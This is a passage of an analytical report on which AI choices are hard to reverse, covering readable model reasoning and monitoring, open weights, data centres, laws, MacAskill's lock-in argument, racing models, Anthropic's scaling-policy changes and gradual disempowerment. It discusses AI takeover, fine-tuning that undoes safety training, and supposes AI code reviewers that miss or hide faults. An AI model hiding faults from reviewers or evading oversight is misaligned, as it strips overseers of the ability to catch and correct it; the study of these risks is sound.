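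Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. On hard problems, a model may need to write things down because it cannot hold every step internally, and on easier ones it may still tend to reveal its plans. Neither reason is guaranteed to last. Training that rewards only final results could make the text less intelligible, and new designs could carry out the intermediate steps in numbers that nobody can read. Even now, the text may not fully show how a model reaches its answer. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how useful the text is for monitoring and consider this when deciding how to train and deploy models.

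A developer that gave up models whose reasoning people can read could easily return to them at first. Returning would become harder if models with unreadable reasoning performed better and companies built products, chips and research tools around them. Any company that went back alone would then have a weaker product. Lock-in could plausibly develop this way, but the argument rests on expert judgement about future designs, and nobody has measured how hard it would be to go back.

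### Publishing a model's weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct, restrict or withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot recall the copies others have made. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate.

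Users can also retrain a published model, which may undo its safety training. In another study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 6.5% in one type of model. The original developer might find a fix, but it could not make anyone install it.

Publication is therefore irreversible, but it may not change the long-run outcome much. If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, the first release brings its benefits and dangers forward by three months. The release matters much more if no comparable one was coming, or if many people build on this particular model. The lag between closed and open models limits how long companies and governments have to prepare once a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model.

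Withholding weights also makes outside research harder. Nearly all the experiments on training described above depended on models that outsiders could download and alter. Schreiber and Goldstein could not test early stopping on OpenAI's GPT-4o because they had no access to its intermediate stages. But withholding is easier to reverse, since a company can still publish the model later but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

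### Data centres and the people who pay for them

Data centres are physically easy to switch off, but building one increases what its owners stand to lose from later safety rules. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a data centre costs $10 billion to build and will earn $12 billion after running costs, and that a proposed safety rule would reduce those earnings to $7 billion. If the rule arrives before construction, the company cancels the project and gives up an expected profit of $2 billion. If it arrives afterwards, the company has already spent the $10 billion and loses $5 billion in earnings, which gives it two and a half times as much reason to fight the rule.

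Lenders, chip makers and power companies with long contracts also gain an interest in keeping AI development on its current course, much as British collieries that owned small coal wagons had an interest in continuing to use them. Governments that want to change course may therefore have to compensate investors or overcome their opposition.

The lock-in created by investment in AI chips and data centres has limits. Chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so owners' stake in them shrinks unless they keep buying. The buildings and grid connections last far longer, but most data centres can run many kinds of software, including safety research, so their owners are committed to selling a large amount of computing but not to one way of using it. The economic reasoning for lock-in is strong, but showing how large the effect is would require direct evidence that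 AI investment has blocked a particular safety rule.

### Laws, company structures and investors

Small details of early rules can spread to later ones. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required reports from developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Regulators could have chosen a different number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth as many. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but eight months later California passed a law that uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to define the most advanced models.

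The order no longer had legal force, but its threshold was familiar, and using it let lawmakers avoid arguing about a new one. California could amend the threshold fairly easily. Until it does, the threshold affects which companies have to comply, and it will miss more models of any given ability as developers learn to get the same results with less computing.

The European Union reversed a decision on when to regulate some AI systems relatively easily, because the rules had not yet begun to apply. The AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, and the first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No regulator was enforcing the duties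 yet, and no company had the experience of being bound by them. Postponement might have been harder a few years later, when companies that had paid to comply would have had a reason to oppose relief for competitors that had not. The duties remain in the law, so Parliament and governments can still let them start on the new dates.

An AI company's legal structure can be hard to change. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI had been founded as a non-profit.

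Investors pushed in the other direction. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, it reserved the right to halve the sum if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganised in October, giving investors ordinary shares and leaving the non-profit in formal control. The founders' choice survived in part because outside officials could enforce it. Voluntary promises lack that enforcement, and competition can weaken them.

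The table ranks these choices from hardest to easiest to reverse. The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement.

| Choice | What reversal would take | Difficulty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Recovering or deleting every copy | Practically impossible | Strong on irreversibility; the effect on long-run outcomes varies |
| Building data centres and signing long contracts | Compensating owners, overcoming their opposition or waiting for chips to age | High for several years | Moderate: sound economic reasoning but little direct measurement |
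| Developing AI around GPUs and the Transformer | New chips, software and expertise | High, though hardware is becoming more varied | Moderate on reinforcement; weak on whether a better alternative exists |
| Giving up readable reasoning | Returning to older designs, perhaps with worse performance | Low at first, possibly high later | Weak: expert judgement |
| Adopting a company structure or a law already in force | Agreement among officials, legislators or investors | Moderate | Moderate: a few clear cases |
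| Choosing what a model learns from | Further training, or a new training run | Usually low while the developer controls the model | Moderate for small models, weak for the largest |
| Passing a rule that has not yet taken effect | An amending law | Low | One clear case |

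## Whether choices made around AGI could become permanent

Chips wear out, legislators amend laws and developers retrain models, so most early choices about AI would lose their influence within a few decades. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could make some choices last as long as civilisation does.

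MacAskill's essay, part of the series *Better Futures*, answers a common objection to planning for the distant future, which is that the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out". The series defines an action's effects as having washed out by a given time if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to the value of any later time (MacAskill 2025). People who accept this objection often make an exception for human extinction, which looks permanent.

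He doubts that extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation in the end. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction therefore mainly affects who lives here, and its long-run value depends on whether their civilisation would be worse than ours. Similarly, AI systems that seized control would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this would make the distant future worse already believes that events this century can predictably affect its quality. (People can also oppose an AI takeover simply because of what it would do to those now alive.)

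MacAskill's argument starts from the premise that people will probably develop AGI this century. He argues that AGI would give those in power new ways to control the future, which some would use, and would remove many of the shocks that used to bring rulers down. What they preserved would depend on events that could have gone differently, and would make the future predictably better or worse.

An effect must meet three conditions to count as "persistent path-dependence". It must be something that could easily not have happened. It must be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, assuming that lifespan is long. And it must predictably change the expected value of even the very distant future. The QWERTY keyboard meets the first condition, but nobody expects typing to last as long as civilisation, and a difference of a few per cent in typing speed matters very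 little.

### What counts as locked in

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. Extinction is one example. Another is "global value lock-in", after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

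Some writers define lock-in as a state that nobody can leave. This leaves out rulers who could change the system at any time but never want to, which MacAskill considers a central case. Others require that something stay the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier MacAskill book on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson took value lock-in to mean that the values controlling people's actions stop changing. *What is lock-in?* quotes a definition on which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Such definitions could miss a case where either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. That country's system of government might then change many times, so that no particular arrangement persists, while the eventual outcome still depends on which country it was.

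MacAskill's preferred definition of lock-in has no exact threshold, because "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree. An event that raises the chance of a democratic future from 50% to 52% is ordinary path-dependence, and one that raises it to 99% is lock-in by almost anyone's standard, but no natural line separates the two. He therefore treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

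### A constitution enforced by AI

The most important of MacAskill's mechanisms is an institution that uses AGI to enforce its own rules. Suppose one government dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
2. Give the AGI the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases.
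3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Restart the original AGI periodically to check that the working systems, which learn and change, still have the same aims.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it.

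All of this depends on being able to align AI. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution of this kind would need only a relatively easy form of alignment. The AI would only need to be at roughly human level, and a dominant government could use slow and expensive alignment methods because it could ban competing systems. They expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if nobody solves even this easier version.

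Progress on alignment could reduce the risk that people lose control to AI while making it easier for a small group to keep control permanently. Both risks matter for a plan that transfers authority to AI systems, as *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) does.

### Other sources of change that could disappear

Empires, religions and moral codes have kept changing so far, which seems to count against permanence. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. His earlier book claimed that history shows a pattern of early flexibility followed by rigidity, a claim that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) called contentious. His newer argument relies less on such a pattern, because he identifies particular causes of past change and explains how technology could remove each one.

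| Development | Source of change it could remove | What could still bring change |
|---|---|---|
| Very long lives, for people or digital minds | Leaders die and others replace them | Leaders can fall in other ways or change their minds |
| Designed successors | New generations reject some of their elders' values | The designers may want independent-minded successors |
| Self-modification | People change their own beliefs and preferences | Those who fix their beliefs may lose power |
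| Concentrated power | Countries, companies and ideologies compete | The ruler may reflect or give up power |
| Technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology | Inventions upset the balance of power | Politics and argument can continue without new inventions |
| Defence that beats attack | Stronger powers conquer weaker ones | Ideas can spread, and owners can trade or give things away |

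These developments matter most in combination. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies. Long life alone would probably have much less effect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Ageing may therefore end few dictatorships directly but still be the main reason that long-lasting ones change direction.

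A government that designed its future citizens' desires could preserve its regime without much repression. They would sincerely support it, so it would have little need to watch them. A free society could also make its current values permanent, without intending to. Moral progress may depend partly on new generations growing up without all their parents' assumptions, and parents or companies that gave new minds the accepted views of the day would end that process.

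Space settlement is the main case in which defence might beat attack indefinitely. MacAskill thinks, without much confidence, that star systems would be easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to move resources across many light-years in view of the defender, who could surround the system with dust destructive to anything travelling near the speed of light. If so, whoever claimed the stars first could keep them. He adds that this alone would not be lock-in, since values could still change while ownership stayed the same.

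### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could gain permanent control in stages, without having the means to secure it at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can very probably hold power for 10 years. It uses that time to make another 20 years very likely, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

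Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and the risk halves in each later one. Its chance of keeping power forever is 90% × 95% × 97.5% and so on, or about 81%. Nearly all the danger comes early, since the chance of surviving the first four periods is already down to 82%. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and a 0.5% chance of surviving 50, and the chance keeps falling towards zero.

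A government whose terms keep getting longer will still fall eventually if each term carries the same risk of losing power. More generally, if the risk per year falls steadily, power can last forever only if the risk falls faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time that has passed. But if the first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and each carries a 10% risk, the government would still have a 17% chance of being in power after 17 terms, or about 1.3 million years, which for most planning purposes is as bad as permanence.

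If escape velocity is possible, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may have passed that point. Some of their values have survived in modified form for about 250 years, and would last far longer if the country reached superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions based on them.

The calculation depends entirely on the risk continuing to fall, which no past regime has achieved for long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, but this is only moderate evidence about the future, because foreign armies defeated it, and a government that ruled the whole world would not face that threat.

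### Whether the effects wash out

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends in detail the objection that MacAskill rejects. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, he argues that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now.

One of his reasons is that small risks accumulate. If people locked in good values and the chance of losing them was only 1% per million years, the values would have a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years. MacAskill can reply that the risk might keep falling. If it started at 1% and halved every million years, the values would have a 98% chance of lasting forever. The two disagree mainly about whether a civilisation could keep making itself more stable, and neither has direct evidence, since no human institution has lasted even 10,000 years.

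Schwitzgebel also argues that people cannot tell which actions would help over such periods. He thinks nobody can justifiably claim that even a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad than good consequences a billion years later. But he accepts planning for the next several centuries, and thinks AI risk deserves attention on that scale. His argument therefore leaves most of the case for planning intact, because a badly chosen regime would be worth avoiding even if it lasted only 500 years.

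The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* makes a related criticism of the third condition. It calls the arguments for contingency and persistence surprisingly robust, but argues that MacAskill gives no evidence that the effects would be predictably good or bad. For example, immortal people might entrench their errors, or they might learn from them and become far wiser than anyone today.

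This is a fair criticism of what MacAskill writes about long lives and much of what he writes about space, but it is too harsh on his discussion of concentrated power, where he does give reasons to expect a bad result. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic, nobody can make a dictator listen to opposing views, and a dictatorship loses the gains from compromise between people with different values. These reasons are imprecise, but they are enough to justify preferring a world in which many people share power.

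### Copying errors and changing values

A document that people copied by hand for a million years would fill up with mistakes, but computers can largely avoid this. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, the majority version has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong there. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%. The errors must be independent, so an institution would keep the copies far enough apart that a single earthquake could not damage them all.

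Preserving an AI system's weights does not guarantee that its values will stay the same in use. The system has to learn about new situations to govern competently, and learning can change values, at least in people. It may also be unclear what an old rule means in new circumstances. For example, the founders of a state might order an AGI to protect democracy without having considered whether a million copies of one digital mind should get a million votes.

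Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could reset its systems often. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original AGI, present the evidence to each in a different order and let them discuss the answer. It could also test its systems in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings. As a last resort, it could forbid philosophical enquiry or halt technological progress to prevent troublesome questions from arising.

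The repaired models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved in some contexts give some reason for doubt, because a permanent institution would need tests that never missed such a fault in anything important. Finnveden and colleagues consider the claims about copying information and resisting outside threats solid, but are less certain of the claims about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. They think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible.

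### Rivals

Permanence is much harder to achieve when several powers compete. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked what would happen if immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values fought. Natural selection might then favour whichever values won, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution.

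Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that such an institution could keep its position cheaply. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with perhaps as much processing power as a human brain, and they expect the price to fall, so an institution with loyal AGI could afford to have an AI watch every person. They also think competition would favor some values over others less strongly once AI was aligned, because AI systems with different goals could be equally good at building factories or weapons. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since a power that spent everything on growth could still overtake one that spent heavily on its citizens' welfare.

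MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to produce something close to dominance, because growth that kept accelerating would turn a small lead into a decisive one. But it is still unclear whether AI research will accelerate itself enough for this to happen. If it does not, several powers may remain roughly equal, and choices could then become permanent only through a treaty they could all verify or weapons that favoured defence indefinitely. Dominance is probably the weakest part of the argument for global lock-in, although a single country could still entrench its own regime without it.

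### Whether anyone would want permanence

MacAskill thinks that people who become able to entrench their power will probably do so, because power helps with nearly any goal and giving it up means risking that someone with opposite values will take it. He cites many past attempts, from the 13th-century crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars to Stalin's Great Terror, which killed around a million people. Rapid change would give leaders another motive. If AGI compressed decades of upheaval into a few years, they might need very stable institutions to survive and stay in office, and could later extend them with little extra effort.

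The historical record is good evidence that rulers want to suppress opposition while they live, but weaker evidence that they would bind themselves forever. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to build an institution they could not alter if they changed their minds. But a ruler who renewed his power every decade could produce much the same result without ever deciding to make his rule permanent. People could also lose influence gradually without any ruler intending it.

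Some forms of permanence might be good. Many people would want a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, or lasting protection for basic rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would still need many of the means of control that a dictator would want, and it would be safe only if nobody could block those sources of change.

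### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement rather than the result of a model or data.

The Pólya urn shows how large this reduction is. With one red ball and one blue, the first draw cuts the variance of red's final share by exactly a third. Red's expected share moves from 50% to either 67% or 33%, and the first colour drawn ends up with the majority three times in four. On MacAskill's estimate, this century would influence the value of the future about as much as the first draw influences red's final share. Later events would still determine much of the outcome, though none would matter as much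 on average, just as no later draw matters as much as the first.

The comparison also clarifies the dispute over his third condition. The expected variance in the future's value can fall only if events change its expected value, just as the first draw changes the expected share of red. Reducing the variety of possible futures does not necessarily change that expected value. If the world settled on one system of government and nobody could tell whether it was better than the alternatives, there would be fewer possible futures but just as much uncertainty about their value. His estimate therefore depends on the least supported part of his argument, the assumption that people can judge which developments are good.

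The estimate also depends on when AGI arrives and how fast progress is afterwards. MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes) that lock-in was one of the weakest points in his case and that his main treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

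A planner can accept that lock-in is plausible without accepting the figure of a third. MacAskill recommends delaying decisions that would be hard to undo, such as who may claim resources in space, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. An expiry date is a safeguard only if someone other than the institution's leaders decides whether to renew the institution. Otherwise, the leaders can extend their power from 10 years to 20 and then to 40.

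## How unsafe outcomes can arise without anyone choosing them

Lasting changes can happen without anyone intending them, unlike when a leader deliberately extends his power from 10 years to 20. Drift is movement towards an outcome that no participant chose, through steps that each looked reasonable to whoever took them.

Suppose 20 boat owners fish the same lake. Each owner catches slightly more every year, because any fish left behind will probably end up in somebody else's net. After ten years the lake is empty, which no owner wanted. By contrast, a fuel spill that killed the fish would be an accident, and poisoning the lake to ruin a neighbour would be misuse. If a single company owned the lake and overfished it, betting that the stock would recover, it would be taking a deliberate gamble.

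One way to recognise drift is to ask whether a single wiser participant could have changed the outcome. A more careful captain might have prevented the spill, and a more cautious company might not have taken the bet. But a fishing boat owner who held back would only have left more fish for the other 19 boats.

Drift can also lead to an accident. If competition pushes an AI company to shorten its safety tests, it may release a system with a fault that longer tests would have found. Engineers can repair the fault, but the repair doesn't remove the competitive pressure to shorten tests.

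### Racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

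Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower has two options:

- It can accept second place. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
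- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, capped at 1, without making it worthwhile for a rival to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, *s* is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, *s* rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

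Neither team wants the 60% risk, which gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could then cut its safety level from 1 to 0.79, finish first and expect 0.79 instead of 0.5. The leader would respond by cutting to 0.98, the follower by cutting to 0.77, and so on until the leader reached 0.4. Every cut is small and benefits the team that makes it.

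The winner knows the odds, so it is taking a gamble. The race is still a case of drift, because both teams would prefer the safe version but neither can bring it about alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities are random, and found that information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

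| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about the standings cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so it can expect the cut to improve its chances only slightly. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut would be enough, and the leader has to respond. The last two rows can switch places in the ranking when enmity and the importance of capability are both low.

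Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know every team's capability or none, not even their own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, provided capability matters enough. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they would need for an agreement, so these results are not a simple argument for it.

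The model leaves out some things that would make a real race safer. In the model, precautions never help a team finish first, whereas real customers avoid systems that misbehave, and one company's safety research can help the others. The model also has only one winner and one moment of danger, so nobody can learn from a smaller failure first.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that all teams agree on how dangerous each level of safety is. If real teams disagree, the least worried team will cut the most precautions without believing it is taking much risk. A leader might also think a rival is closer than it is and give up safety unnecessarily. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of the risk from AI. The model is more useful for showing that small leads and a strong dislike of losing to a particular rival make competitors less careful.

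### A pledge to pause

A company can try to resist competitive pressure by making commitments in advance. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. The policy set capability thresholds, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next one. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI.

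The pledge always had an exception, which widened over time. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed weaker safeguards if any other leading developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate.

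Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, but only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
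- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The first promise closely resembles the racing model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the danger is greatest in the model.

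The policy's main justification is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it lacked good evidence that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

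Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the old pledge distorted the company's judgement. He says that admitting a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He does not think, however, that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

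Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as a chance to overtake them. If he is right, the problem is worse than in the racing example, where both teams would prefer a safe race.

Critics focus on trust. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked a sceptic by writing that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said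 he had never believed in the policy.

However, Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Zvi gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company still largely assesses itself, though, and other companies might copy the weaker pledge without copying the reports. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

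Anthropic and its critics agree on more than their argument suggests, since few on either side expected the company to stop development alone while its rivals carried on. Over two and a half years, its promise to stop if development became unsafe turned into a promise to stop if it was well ahead or its rivals were careful too. This fits the definition of drift well, because each revision was a defensible response to what other companies were doing or might do.

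If every company adopted the new kind of pledge, they might all stay careful because each could see that the others were, or none might be careful because each was waiting for the rest. Either situation could last, and which one they ended up in could depend on who moved first.

It is less clear that the change has made Anthropic's conduct more dangerous. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in late November the company delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. So the company can still slow down without a pledge, but outsiders now have to rely on its leaders' judgement at the time.

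### Growing reliance on AI

Drift can also happen without rivals. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled a person who does many similar tasks and delegates a share *p* of them to AI. The person has a skill level θ and the AI has a skill level θₐ, both between 0 and 1. The person improves by practising, gets worse by delegating, and delegates more whenever the AI does the work better. In slightly simplified notation:

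- Rate of change of skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − *d p* θ]
- Rate of change of delegation = *k p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here *d* is how strongly skills fade without use, and *k* is how quickly habits change. The first square bracket is the gain from practice minus the loss from delegation. The second bracket is the person's error minus the AI's, so delegation grows exactly when the AI is more skilled. The terms outside the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

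If the share of delegated tasks never changes, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. For example, with *d* at 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, it ends up at 0.54. If delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes. The person either reaches full skill and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses the skill completely.

Suppose the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and *d* is still 2. The tipping point is then delegating one third of tasks. A person who delegates 30% gets enough practice to overtake the AI, sees that their own work is better and delegates less. If they delegate 40% instead, they fall behind the AI, which gives them a reason to delegate more.

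Better AI makes the second outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the person who delegated 30% of their tasks and would have kept their skill now loses it. At that level, anyone whose skill is no higher than the AI's will lose it by delegating just over 11%. In all these cases, results may improve at first because the AI does the delegated tasks better, so the person has no reason to think anything is wrong.

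Huang and Vishnoi chose these equations partly because they are easy to analyse, and intend them to illustrate a general pattern, not to predict anyone's behaviour. They cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which people got better immediate results with AI but remembered less or did worse in later tests without it. These studies support the individual parts of the model better than they support the existence of a tipping point. The model also assumes that anyone who never uses AI will eventually reach perfect skill, which makes not delegating look better than it is.

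Few people regret relying on calculators, which are cheap and reliable, but losing a skill matters much more for safety when people need it to check AI. An AI company might let its systems review more and more of their own code because they find more bugs than its engineers do. If the systems began to miss or hide a serious fault years later, the company might have few engineers left who could notice.

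### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument about whole societies. People could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power, simply because institutions came to need them less. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how the paper applies this to three areas:

- **The economy:** AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions, until people have little part in either.
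- **Culture:** AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses to manipulate them.
- **Politics:** AI runs the state efficiently, but citizens no longer have a real say in it.

Governments currently depend on people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even an undemocratic government has some reason to keep its population healthy and educated. Companies depend on staff, who can leave or strike. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would lose much less by neglecting people. People could lose power in this way without anyone choosing it, because a firm might replace its accountants with AI only to save money, and voters might welcome AI in public services because it makes them cheaper.

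Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. People who lose their wages have less money to spend on political campaigns, and governments may then favour the owners of AI systems even more. Jedlička calls the result "systemic drift", an effectively irreversible process in which institutions gradually stop serving human interests. The definition of "drift" given above is broader, since it also covers a fast race.

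Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that such scenarios are unlikely to happen as described. His main objection is that they present technology as what drives social change, with too little attention to how people and institutions shape technology in return. One sign of this is that all their feedback loops make matters worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, since people have often organised against changes they disliked. He adds that different political systems will adopt AI at different speeds, so countries may not all follow the same path.

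He also emphasises that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects. If enough customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their influence might resist it long before it does.

This objection gives good reason to doubt that the scenario would unfold smoothly, but less reason to doubt that it is dangerous. Jedlička himself expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society works, even before such AI arrives. Development might then split into several paths, go into reverse or jump ahead. Opposition could lead to better rules, but also to serious conflict, in which governments might be even less willing to slow down.

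Opposition also depends on people having some power left. Workers can strike effectively while employers still need them, and citizens can bargain with the state while it relies on their taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how AI would affect wages and taxes, resistance would be most effective early, when the problem is hardest to see.

### When societies correct their mistakes

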